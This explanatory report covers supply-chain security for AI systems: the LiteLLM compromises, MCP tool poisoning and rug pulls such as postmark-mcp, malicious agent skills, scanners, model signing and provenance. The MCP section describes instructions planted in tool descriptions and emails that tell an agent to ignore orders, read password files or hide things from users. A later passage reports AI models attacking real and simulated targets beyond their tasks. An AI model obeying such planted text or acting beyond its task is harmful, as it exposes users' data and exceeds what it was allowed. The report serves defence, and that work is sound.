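4. The attacker tried to get a change to the release system approved in the normal way and failed. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch off the protection and made the release system take its code from another repository.
5. On 21 October, the attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and another to approve it.

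The other repository belonged to "Berri-AI", while LiteLLM's real account is "BerriAI". Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed the office laptop rule so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes. Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway. A second person's approval gave no protection because the attacker controlled both accounts.

These findings replaced an earlier explanation. On the day of the attack, LiteLLM suspected that the attacker had entered through a software flaw and found the tokens in logs. News reports from that week repeat the earlier explanation.

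| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the attackers published | Uploaded directly to PyPI with a stolen token | Used the official release system with stolen GitHub identities |
| Malicious versions | 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 1.107.0 |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads from PyPI | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official container image | Clean | Malicious |

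The October download figure comes from Wiz, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*. LiteLLM had about 23 million downloads a week by then, so PyPI's method would give an unpinned share of about 21%, less than half the March share. The drop may be because more users pinned their versions or waited before updating, but the two counts may not be directly comparable.

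The malware again ran whenever Python started, but it targeted AI tools more than its predecessor did. Help Net Security reports that it looked for the login files of the coding assistants Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, and for model providers' keys in LiteLLM's database. Within about four and a half hours, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the credentials could access. Wiz connects this with "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI models at a victim's expense. Ankura (2026) says that nobody had established a link between this attack and the one in March.

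According to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso*, security companies detected the malicious release within six minutes. But Jensen and Wang say LiteLLM learned of it only shortly before 13:00 UTC, about 80 minutes after publication. If both accounts are right, most of the exposure window was the delay between detecting the malware and alerting someone who could remove it.

### Overwritten container tags

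Software usually requests a container image by its tag, a label such as `latest` or `main-stable`. The tag points to an image, and anyone with permission to write to the registry can make it point to a different one. An attacker who gains that permission can upload a malicious image and move an existing tag to it. Computers already running the old image are unaffected, but any computer that requests the tag again receives the malicious one.

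In the October attack, the tags `latest`, `main-latest`, `main-stable` and the tag for version 1.107.0 all pointed to the malicious LiteLLM image. The image remained available until 14:20 UTC, almost an hour after PyPI blocked the package, because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could change the container registry.

LiteLLM made its container tags unchangeable after March, according to IT-Administrator. This can protect the tag of a particular version, but a tag such as `latest` has to point to each new release. A company that wants the same image every time can request it by digest, a hash of the image's contents, which still identifies that image if somebody points the tag to another one.

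The Trivy attack used the same weakness on GitHub, where version labels can also be moved to different code, so projects that requested a familiar version of Trivy's component received new, malicious code. PyPI therefore advises developers to name the exact commit.

### Attacks that use an AI agent, and attacks by one

In most of the attacks above, the published package differed from the public source code. The Ultralytics malware came from the build cache, the March versions of LiteLLM had no matching release on GitHub, and the official source for LiteLLM's October version was clean. Comparing each package with its source could have exposed all three.

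That comparison would not have exposed the July 2025 attack on the Amazon Q extension. The malicious code was in the extension's own source when Amazon released it, so source and release would have matched. Detecting it required someone to recognise the change itself as malicious, and the harmful part was a plain-language instruction to an AI agent.

AI agents have also carried out supply-chain attacks themselves during testing. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic's models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, and that a malicious PyPI package from one of them, Mythos 5, had run on 15 systems. The Next Web reported in September that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, had completed an unrequested supply-chain attack against simulated targets in 29.2% of the UK AI Security Institute's test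 runs.

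## How does an agent tool become malicious after it has been approved?

An approved agent tool can become malicious if its publisher releases a changed version, if the operator of its server alters it, or if an outsider takes over the account it comes from. The change can be in the tool's code, as in a compromised software package, or in text the tool supplies to the model, which an agent may follow as an instruction.

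### How an agent finds and uses a tool

MCP, which Anthropic introduced in late 2024, has become the common way to connect tools to language models. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, explains that a client, the software around the model, passes the tools' descriptions to the model and carries out the calls that the model selects. The main messages have names, which appear in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026). For the company assistant's email tool, the exchange runs roughly as follows:

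1. The client connects to the MCP server with an opening message, `initialize`.
2. The client requests a list of tools with `tools/list`. The server returns each tool's name, a description in plain language and the values it needs, such as a recipient and a subject.
3. The client puts the descriptions into the model's context, the text that the model reads before it answers, along with the employee's request.
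4. The model picks a tool and writes the values for it. The client sends them to the server as `tools/call`.
5. The server runs the tool's code and returns a result, such as "message sent" or the text of an email. The client adds the result to the context, and the model decides what to do next.

A skill is a folder containing an instruction file, `SKILL.md`, and sometimes scripts. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes how skills are loaded: when an agent judges a skill's description useful for the task, it loads the full instructions into its context. Any scripts then run on the user's computer with the user's permissions.

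### Description, code and returned content

An attacker can put instructions for the model in a tool's description, which security researchers call tool poisoning. Kraishan's examples include instructions to ignore earlier orders, to read a file of passwords before acting, and to hide something from the user. The model reads the description before it calls any tool, so the attack can work even if nobody uses the poisoned tool. It can also change how the model uses other tools, since all the descriptions are in the same context. For example, a sentence in a calendar tool's description could lead the assistant to copy outgoing mail to an extra address through an uncompromised email tool. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) notes that the agent cannot tell such a malicious server from a legitimate one.

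An attacker can instead change the code that the server runs during a call. The model receives only the result. If the code sends an email correctly and also sends a copy elsewhere, the result still reads "message sent".

Content returned by a tool can also carry an attack, because the client adds it to the context. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes how instructions in such content can alter an agent's later decisions. Even an uncompromised email tool will return a stranger's message, along with any instructions in it, when the assistant searches the mailbox. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a now-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose private data without the user clicking on anything. Checking the tool's files would not have prevented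 this, because the malicious instructions were in the email.

An agent acts on a tool's description, so changing one sentence of it can change what the agent does with an employee's mail. Programmers usually treat descriptions as documentation that no computer executes, but for an agent the description is a component of the tool. A company that records a hash of the code but not of the description has therefore approved only part of the tool.

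Much of a malicious skill's attack can be in text. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills and labelled 632 vulnerabilities in them. Of these, 532 (84.2%) were in `SKILL.md` files, and only 8.5% were in executable code. The attacks still involved conventional malware. The most common technique, with 159 instances, was to download and run code from another server. At least 59 of those instances must have been in `SKILL.md` files, because only 100 vulnerabilities were elsewhere.

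### The postmark-mcp rug pull

The best-documented rug pull involved postmark-mcp, the fake email tool from 2025 described earlier. Postmark had published the code for its genuine tool on GitHub but not on npm. According to Postmark's *Security Alert* and the security company Koi, someone copied that code to npm under the same name. The Hacker News (2025) gives the dates of the first two events below, and Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) gives the date of Koi's report.

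| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 September | A developer uploads the package to npm, and the early versions work as expected |
| 17 September | Version 1.0.16 appears, with one added line of code |
| 25 September | Koi reports the attack |

The added line made the attacker a hidden (BCC) recipient of every message. Koi lists password resets, invoices and internal memos among the mail at risk. According to Semgrep, the tool could send messages but not read an inbox, so the attacker got only mail that agents sent through it.

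Users who had approved the tool received the new version if their software fetched the latest release. The tool kept its name and purpose, and its description did not need to change. Users who had pinned an earlier version would have kept the harmless code.

The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted them. If they did so by the day of Koi's report, the malicious version was available for about eight days at most. But copies that users had already installed kept sending mail to the attacker until somebody removed them. OSV then published *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record of the malicious package, on 26 September.

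#### How many people did it affect?

The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads over the package's lifetime, which is the only firm count. That total includes the harmless versions and any repeat downloads, so the number of people who installed version 1.0.16 is unknown.

Koi's larger figures are estimates. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, treated each of those as an organisation and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

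1,500 × 20% = 300 organisations

300 × 10 to 50 = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day

Koi openly presents this as guesswork. It had no data behind the 20% or the number of emails, and it named no victim.

Only two days passed between the package's upload and its malicious release, so the attacker published seven or eight versions a day. These dates also undermine a common account of the case, in which both Koi and Postmark describe trust built over 15 versions and Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate "for months" before it becomes malicious. A buyer who checked the release dates would have seen that the package was brand new, though its publisher looked more established, with 31 other packages.

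### Local and remote tools

A company can install a tool on its own computers or use one that someone else runs on a remote server. With a local tool, the company has the files, so it can pin a version, record the hash and keep using the same code for as long as it likes.

A company that uses a remote tool has only its address. The operator can change the tool's code or description at any time, and the company receives no new file and may see no new version number. *MCP-38* (2026), a classification of threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol has no built-in integrity check for tool definitions and that clients did not alert users when a definition changed. The client could save a copy of the description and compare it with the current one, but it cannot inspect the operator's code.

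Checking a server's version number can miss changes in its tools' behavior. *ProbeID* (2026) repeatedly sent the same requests to tools on 16 servers and compared the answers over several weeks. Seven tools gave different answers, although every server still reported its original version. At least one change was probably innocent, since that tool reports current conditions.

A local tool's behaviour can change even if its files stay the same. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes a skill called project-init that, after one use, makes every later agent session fetch and run code from the attacker's server. The attacker can then change that code without altering the files the company approved. A company that pins a tool therefore also has to check what the tool downloads.

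Skills can also change hands. Skills.sh, a large skill registry, downloads skills directly from their authors' GitHub repositories. If an author renames an account, an outsider may be able to register the old name and recreate the repository, much as attackers can with abandoned Hugging Face accounts. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found seven repositories that could be taken over this way. Together they supplied 121 skills on Skills.sh and another site, SkillsDirectory. Most had few users, but one had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names to keep attackers out.

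### Most changes are harmless

Kraishan examined the whole public MCP registry as of August 2026, with 21,643 servers and records going back to September 2025. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had silently changed what they advertised, for instance by rewriting a description while keeping the same identifiers. These servers number about 3,600, or 17% of the registry, and 370 of them had moved their remote address to a different host under the same registry name.

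A remote tool's move to a new host could indicate a rug pull, but it also happens when a developer changes hosting company. Kraishan did not contact the servers or establish that any of the moves was malicious.

Other studies also suggest that tools change often in ordinary use. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified 32.5% of the original MCP tools in its set and retired 22.1% by the latest versions. Bharti's study, summarised in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), found a lower rate, with registry descriptions changing for only 8.6% of 19,099 servers in 88.6 days. That study covered a shorter period than Kraishan's and counted only descriptions, so the two results are compatible. An alert for every change would mostly report routine maintenance.

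The registry data also has a serious gap because it does not include tool definitions. The registry's short description of each server is for people choosing one, but the model reads separate tool descriptions that the server sends when the client connects. An attacker could poison those without leaving any trace in the registry. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026), an 89-day study of MCP servers, acknowledges that its data does not cover the live tools.

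### How many tools are malicious?

The large studies of MCP servers mostly measure weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for suspicious patterns and flagged at least one serious weakness in 11.1%. A manual check of a sample showed that many of the scanner's findings were wrong, and correcting for this lowered the figure to about 7.6%. The check covered seven of the scanner's eight categories but not tool poisoning.

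*Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 internet-facing servers by interacting with them. It also shows that remote tools are hard to track, because 193 of the 464 servers the researchers confirmed in one round were missing three days later.

Liu and colleagues tried to count malicious skills directly. In January 2026, they collected 98,380 skills from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They searched the text and code for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran those in isolated containers with fake passwords as bait, and 762 did something suspicious. Two researchers then reviewed each of these and confirmed 157 as malicious, more than half of them the work of a single actor. One, named "email", sent a hidden copy of every message to an attacker, as postmark-mcp had done.

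*MalSkills* (2026) describes a detector that flagged 620 skills in a larger collection, and manual review confirmed 400 of them. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, published the verdicts of ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw skills.

| Study | Skills examined | Basis for calling a skill malicious | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two registries | Suspicious behaviour in a test, then review by two people | 157 | 0.16% |
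| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 from seven registries | Automated detection, then manual review | 400 | About 0.27% |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 from ClawHub | Automated verdict, almost always by GPT-5.5 | 206 | 0.3% |

The shares are similar, but the studies used different methods and definitions. ClawHub classifies as "malicious" some tools that help users break other sites' rules, such as a skill for getting past CAPTCHAs. Koc and colleagues also warn against using their data to measure how common malicious skills are.

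Liu and colleagues call their count a lower bound. They re-examined 413 of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If the rest were similar, about 80 more skills would be malicious, raising the share to roughly 0.24%. Most of the others in that sample had triggers that never went off during the 60-second test. The researchers do not say how many of those would have done harm, so the true share could be considerably higher.

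Each of these studies classified skills as it found them, so the results cannot show how many of the malicious skills were once harmless. The frequency of rug pulls therefore remains unknown.

#### Counts from security vendors

Security companies have published much larger numbers. Koc and colleagues cite an audit by Koi that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub (12%), a count Koi later raised to 824. According to *SKILLLITE* (2026), Cisco said in March 2026 that one campaign had planted over 800 malicious skills in ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry.

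The 20% figure does not fit the registry's size at the time. Holzbauer and colleagues report that ClawHub offered 18,412 skills on 9 March, so Koi's 824 would be about 4.5% of them. Eight hundred skills would be 20% of a registry of 4,000, so Cisco may have used an earlier total.

The number of malicious skills is more credible than the percentage. *MalSkillBench* contains 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories, though some may also be on Koi's list. Most come from a few large campaigns, so the count largely depends on how many copies a few attackers uploaded. Later surveys of ClawHub cannot disprove the early figures, because the registry may have removed many of the skills by then.

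The headline of Snyk's study, which Holzbauer and colleagues cite, refers to 1,467 "malicious payloads". That is 36.82% of the 3,984 skills studied, the same share that Holzbauer and colleagues describe as having security weaknesses, including minor ones such as careless handling of passwords. In *Technical Report* (2026), Snyk's researchers say they manually confirmed 76 malicious skills. They had not reviewed everything their detectors flagged, so 76 is not a complete count, but it is better supported than 1,467.

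### Scanners disagree

Holzbauer and colleagues compared five scanners on the same 27,111 skills. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five. Koc and colleagues found similar disagreement among three scanners on ClawHub, where 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner.

The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal, which combines dozens of antivirus programs, flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub judged malicious. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions, flagged only 6.8% of them, but it also flagged nearly a third of the skills that ClawHub judged clean. One of these clean skills copied a user's meeting notes to local files, which is risky but was the skill's stated purpose.

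Examining the GitHub project around a skill can resolve many of these alarms. Holzbauer and colleagues did this for 2,887 cases that two scanners had flagged, and only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That share applies to the flagged cases in the sample, not to skills in general. The researchers had to leave out ClawHub, where vendors had reported the largest attacks, because its skills have no GitHub project to examine. An attacker can also build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

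*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) tested scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills.

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 73 | 33 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a small language model | 68 | 40 |
| YARA | 73 | 49 |
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor | 26 | 17 |

Cisco's scanner flagged more than half of the harmless skills in this test, but only 14% to 17% of all the skills it scanned in the study by Holzbauer and colleagues. The harmless skills in this test may have been unusually difficult, or the two teams may have used different settings.

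Scanners for MCP servers have done worse in at least one test. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) reports that mcp-scan caught only four of 120 malicious servers that the researchers generated. The scanner also has to start a server to examine it, so any malicious start-up code runs before the scan finishes.

### Do limited permissions matter more than vetting?

With scanners this unreliable, a company might do better to assume that any tool could be malicious and limit the damage it can do. People are not much better than scanners at judging tools. In a test with 20 participants, *Beyond the Protocol* (2025) found that 15 chose at least one malicious MCP server. Even after a warning that some servers were malicious, only one participant identified all four. Limits on permissions work even if nobody has recognised the attack. Qi and colleagues recommend giving each tool only the access it needs,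 restricting what its credentials can do, and running it in an isolated environment (a sandbox).

The email tool postmark-mcp is a hard test of this approach because its functions were already narrow. It could send a message with or without a template, list templates and report delivery statistics. The attacker stole mail by using the permission to send, which the tool needed.

The company could have prevented the theft by having its mail service reject any message with a recipient, visible or hidden, who was not on an approved list. The mail service has to enforce this rule because a malicious tool could ignore a rule in its own code. The rule would inconvenience employees, since the assistant could not write to a new supplier until someone had added the address to the list.

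An employee asked to approve each message would normally not see the hidden recipient, because the approval screen would show the message as the model wrote it, before postmark-mcp added the recipient. It would be safer to let the tool only save drafts, which employees would then check and send from their own mail program.

A malicious tool can also bypass the mail service and send stolen text straight to the attacker's server. A sandbox that allows connections only to the mail service would block this if it is in place before the tool is installed. OSV's *MAL-2026-6922* (2026) records mcp-server-pg, an npm package reported in July 2026 that collected usernames and configuration files as soon as somebody installed it. Limits on what an agent may ask a tool to do would not have prevented this theft, because it happened before any agent used the package.

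Some attacks succeed even when each tool's permissions are sensibly limited. The email tool could change the bank account number in an invoice and send it to the right customer, using only its permission to send to approved recipients. A poisoned calendar tool with no access to mail could still influence what the assistant writes with the email tool, through the calendar tool's description. Limited permissions should come first where the company can say in advance what a tool must never do, such as write to strangers. They cannot ensure that the tool sends the message the employee approved, so the company still has to know that the code and descriptions in use are the ones it reviewed.

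## What does checking a component once establish?

A single check can establish that a component's files match the ones a named publisher released. The files may still be unsafe, someone may later find a problem in them, and the system may run different files from the ones that were checked.

Suppose the publisher of the company assistant's base model offers it on Hugging Face with a signature and a signed record of its training. In a thorough acceptance check, the company pins the model to a specific revision, compares hashes, verifies the signature, reads the training record and records the results in an AI bill of materials.

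### Fixing the revision

To fix the revision, the company writes a commit's identifier into the code that downloads the model. Later downloads return the same files or fail. Most kinds of component allow a similarly exact request, but services that run on someone else's computers do not.

| Component | Loose request | Exact request |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Account and model name, or the branch "main" | Full commit identifier |
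| Dataset made of web addresses | The list of addresses | The list with a hash for each file |
| Python package | Name, or a range of versions | Version and file hash in a lock file |
| Container image | A tag such as `latest` | Digest |
| Hosted model | Model name | None that the company can verify |
| Remote email tool | Server address | None that the company can verify |

A pin covers only the component it names. For packages, a complete lock file also pins all their dependencies.

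Pinning a component to a commit protects against account takeovers and malicious updates, but not against anything harmful already in that commit. It also blocks security fixes until somebody reviews a newer version and updates the pin.

### Comparing hashes

The company next compares the hash of each downloaded file with an expected value, which has to come from a source it can trust.

Many tools take the expected hash from the first download. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes how this works in the programming language Go. The installer hashes a package when a developer first adds it, saves the hash in the project, and rejects later downloads that differ. If an attacker altered the first download, the installer saves the hash of the altered version and later rejects the genuine one. A central database of hashes would help, but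 users would have to trust whoever can edit it.

Comparing hashes stops damaged downloads and tampering by a mirror site, but not an attacker who can also replace the published hash.

### Signing a model that consists of many files

A signature protects the list of hashes itself. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, present a common format for signing models, developed at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The publisher's software uses it as follows:

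1. It computes a hash for each file in the model, such as the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
2. It writes the file names and hashes into one list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.

The publisher could instead sign each file separately. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, advises against this in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025). Users would have to collect and check many signatures, and files from different versions could get mixed together even though each had a valid signature. One signature over the manifest binds all the files together as a set.

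To verify the model, the company's software first checks the signature on the manifest. It then hashes the local files and compares the hashes with the signed values, as Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) explains. If an attacker has replaced only the tokenizer, the weights will match but the verification will fail. For very large models, the software can hash sections of a file in parallel.

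A signature covers only the files the publisher listed in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested an attack on releases in which, as is common, the weights are signed but templates and other small files are not. The attacker could change the unsigned files without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would have prevented the attack, but the paper describes this as rare on open model sites.

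### How an identity replaces a long-lived key

With traditional signing, a publisher keeps one private key for years, and anyone who steals it can sign malware until users stop trusting the key. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets the publisher sign with an existing account instead, such as a Google or GitHub login. Sigstore's *Security model* describes the process, which has five main steps:

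1. The signing program creates a private key and a public key in memory.
2. The publisher logs in through the account provider. An automated training job can prove its own identity in a similar way.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity for a short time.
4. The program signs the manifest with the private key, which it never writes to disk.
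5. The program stores the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log that adds a signed timestamp.

The certificate soon expires, but the signature remains usable because the company can verify from the timestamp that the publisher signed while the certificate was valid.

The company also has to decide in advance whose signature it will accept, because an attacker can sign a malicious model with their own account and produce a valid signature. IBM's instructions for its Granite models therefore require the user to specify both the expected email identity and the login service that confirms it. IBM's *Signature verification* still calls model signing an experimental feature.

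A correctly checked signature shows that nobody altered the model between signing and verification. CoSAI claims that this completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor changing a model. That is true of the files themselves, but a distributor could still deliver an older signed version with a known flaw, and only a pinned revision or hash would reveal the switch. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) adds that the signature identifies the signer but not the registry that delivered the file.

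Signing doesn't stop an attacker who controls the publisher's account. Sigstore's *Threat Model* states that a signature doesn't guarantee that the signer should have signed the component or that the component is "good". In the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, the attackers uploaded malware directly to PyPI. In the second attack, that October, the attacker used stolen GitHub identities to make the official release system sign malware, so a signature check would have accepted it.

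Tampering can also happen before the publisher signs. CoSAI notes that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its release, so it recommends signing the model as soon as training finishes and again at publication.

### What the transparency log adds

Rekor is a transparency log, a public record to which Sigstore can add entries but from which nobody can remove or change one without detection. It uses a structure called a Merkle tree. The log's software hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until one value is left. For four entries a, b, c and d, with H as the hash function, that value is:

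H( H( H(a), H(b) ), H( H(c), H(d) ) )

Changing any entry changes the final value. Outsiders who saved an earlier value can therefore check that the log still contains everything it contained then. Proving that one entry is in the log takes one hash for each level of the tree, or about 20 hashes in a log with a million entries.

An attacker with a stolen account can obtain a valid certificate. However, Sigstore's rules require users' software to reject a signature whose certificate is missing from the public log, so the attacker must leave a trace that the real publisher can find.

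Trail of Bits stresses that an entry isn't trustworthy just because it is in the log, and that the log loses most of its value if nobody monitors new entries. A publisher can use a monitoring program to get an alert whenever someone signs something with its identity. Until the publisher reads the alert and warns users, the company's acceptance check would still approve the malicious release.

### Reading the provenance

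The signature identifies who released the base model, and the provenance records how they made it. The usual starting point for provenance is two frameworks developed for ordinary software. One of them, in-toto, defines a format for attestations, which contain the hashes of the files concerned, the type of claim, and the claim itself, such as "this build system made these files from this source code". A signature on the attestation shows who made the claim.

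SLSA defines what a build's provenance should contain and how well the build system should protect it. SLSA's *Tracks* describes provenance as a record of who built a component, by what process and from what inputs. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists further details that the record can include, among them build settings and the hashes of dependencies. The current version, 1.2, has four levels for builds, which SLSA's *Build* sets out:

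| Level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | None |
| Build L1 | Provenance that shows how the package was built | Against mistakes and missing documentation |
| Build L2 | Signed provenance from a hosted build platform | Against tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | A hardened build platform | Against tampering during the build |

Some papers, including *Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, still use an older SLSA scheme with levels numbered 1 to 4, so "SLSA level 3" can be ambiguous on its own.

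Requiring provenance stops an attacker who builds a component elsewhere and uploads it with a stolen publishing token, as in the second round of the Ultralytics attack. It would not have stopped the first round, in which the malicious packages came from the official build. Build L3 addresses that kind of attack, but the company relies on the publisher's build platform to meet the standard.

#### Why training is harder to attest than compiling

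An outsider can often test the provenance of ordinary software by repeating the build. A reproducible build yields exactly the same bytes from the same source code and environment, so a different result is a reason to suspect tampering. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) reports that more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, passed this test.

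Training makes such a test much harder. Software chooses random starting values and shuffles the data, though recording the random seeds can make these choices repeatable. The arithmetic is more awkward because computers round their results, so the order of additions can matter. With numbers that keep about 16 significant digits, for example:

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 1

10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 0

In the second line, adding 1 to such a large number has no effect after rounding. Graphics processors add many numbers at once and may not use the same order each time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) explains that careful settings can make training repeatable on one platform, but generally not across different processors or versions of the training software.

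Some experts think people overstate the difficulty of reproducing a model exactly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* cites the Software Engineering Institute, an American research centre, which regards it as a set of well-understood engineering problems. The paper also describes a method that exactly reproduced six open-source models and one commercial one. To reproduce a large language model, however, the company would also need matching hardware and the money to train the whole model again.

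Even writing a complete record is difficult. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) suggests attesting the datasets and their versions, the training code, the software environment, the settings and random seeds, the hardware, and the training logs. But *Same same but also different* (Chuvakin, 2025), an account of Google's approach, reports that training often consists of improvised steps that no central configuration records. Tools for tracking dataset versions are also less mature than those for code.

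Since the company can't repeat the training, it has to trust whoever attests to it. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that an attacker who compromises the training environment or the attestation system can produce valid provenance for a poisoned run. They consider it most practical for outsiders to repeat the predictable steps, such as preparing the data, and compare hashes, so that only the training step has to be trusted.

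Specialised hardware could make the record of that step more reliable. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, can sign a statement about which program ran on which inputs. *Atlas* (2025) uses such hardware to record a model's development, but leaves support for training across several protected machines to future work. This is a serious gap because developers normally train large models on many machines. Even a perfect record would list a poisoned dataset without showing that it was poisoned.

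### Recording the result in an AI bill of materials

Last, the company records what it accepted. For the base model, a useful entry would include the commit, the file hashes, the signer's identity, the location of the provenance record and the date of the check. The entry should also list any adapter the company adds.

Two standards dominate this kind of record, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from OWASP. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) notes that ordinary software bills of materials omit some of what people need to know about models and datasets. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) describes the AI versions of both standards, which can also cover models, datasets, frameworks, configurations and provenance.

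Most publishers supply only part of this information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* used an OWASP tool to generate CycloneDX files for 97,940 Hugging Face models, each with more than 100 downloads. The files averaged 54.3 out of 100 for completeness. They always contained the basic fields, such as a serial number, but covered only 19.5% of the model-card information. About 73% gave a licence, 39% named a dataset and 25% gave training settings. These figures partly depend on what the tool could extract from each repository.

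A more complete list doesn't necessarily describe a safer model. The score rises when a publisher fills in a field, even if the entry is false, and a publisher who lists a poisoned dataset scores higher than one who lists none. The list also describes what went into the model, so it doesn't show whether the model learned a backdoor from it. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* warns against treating an inventory or a signed attestation as proof that a system is safe.

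A bill of materials does not stop attacks by itself, but it helps the company respond faster. If researchers discover that someone poisoned a particular dataset, the company can search its records for models trained on it. Without the records, staff would have to reconstruct the history of every model in use.

### Why one check is not enough

The argument against trusting a component after one check has three premises:

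1. Components change after people approve them.
2. People learn new things about components that have not changed.
3. The component that a system runs may differ from the one that somebody checked.

If any of these is true of a component, last year's approval doesn't show that the component in use today is acceptable.

There is strong evidence that a component can change after it has been checked. Many MCP servers have silently changed what they advertise, attackers have pointed existing container tags to different images, and providers can replace a hosted model at any time.

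#### The reply: keep a copy and fix its hash

A company can answer this first premise by keeping its own copy of each component and accepting only the hash it reviewed. No publisher, registry or thief of a publishing token can then alter that copy from outside. Companies that stayed with earlier copies would have avoided the recent malicious versions of LiteLLM, the TanStack packages and postmark-mcp, which all arrived as new releases. Constantly checking for updates can bring malware in sooner.

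This is a good reply for the assistant's base model, dataset, packages and container image, because the company can store them and leave them alone, which removes the problem of outside changes. It does not work for the hosted model or a remote email tool, because the company has no copy to keep. The company must also accept some updates eventually, since old software accumulates known security flaws.

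#### A fixed hash does not keep knowledge up to date

A stored copy may have been malicious from the start. Suppose a company had reviewed version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp on 18 September 2025, a day after its release, missed the malicious line of code, and pinned that version by its hash. Koi reported the attack on 25 September, which gave the company good reason to remove the tool. But the file's hash had not changed, so pinning would have kept the malicious version in place.

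New information about a component's origins can also emerge later. Chuvakin points out that a flaw discovered in a pretrained model may affect every model built from it. A company using one of those models would need to act even though neither its file nor the publisher's signature had changed.

Signing identities also need to be rechecked. If a publisher learns that someone misused its account in March, a company that accepted a signature from that account in April has to reconsider it. Sigstore therefore advises users to decide in advance how they will handle revoked identities and components. The signature remains mathematically valid, so the company will learn of the problem only if it checks for announcements of misused accounts.

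#### The checked file may not be the file in use

Through carelessness, a server can load a different file from the one that was checked, for example when a reviewer approves the base model on a laptop but the server downloads another copy by name. Someone could also replace the approved file on the server after the check. A fixed hash catches either problem only if the server computes the hash of the file it is about to load. CoSAI recommends verifying signatures again just before the software reads the model into memory, which is already a repeated check.

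Converting a model creates a harder problem. Many people run quantized models, in which each weight uses fewer bits. Volunteers often make these files, so the developer's signature on the original weights doesn't cover them.

Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of GGUF files on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion and get the same file. The original weights and calibration data appeared to be available for 148 of them, but no file or model card fully described the software environment used for the conversion.

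The processor used to quantize a model can affect the resulting file. In a typical 4-bit format, the software stores each weight as a small whole number and later multiplies it by a scale shared with neighbouring weights to recover an approximate value. It chooses the scale through many small calculations. Some processors can multiply and add in one operation that rounds once, while others round after each step. This difference can change the scale and therefore the file's bytes, so a different hash doesn't prove tampering.

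The zero-out-of-198 result comes from a strict test, since GGUF has no standard field for the missing details, so it does not mean that nobody could reproduce the files. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories and succeeded with only one using the published information. After they supplied the missing conversion recipe and used a suitable compiler setting, they reproduced seven of the eight on one common type of processor.

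A volunteer's signature on the quantized file would prove only who published it. A dishonest volunteer could add a backdoor and sign the result. Repeating the conversion would expose that change, but not a backdoor in the original weights, because even a conversion done honestly would carry that backdoor over.

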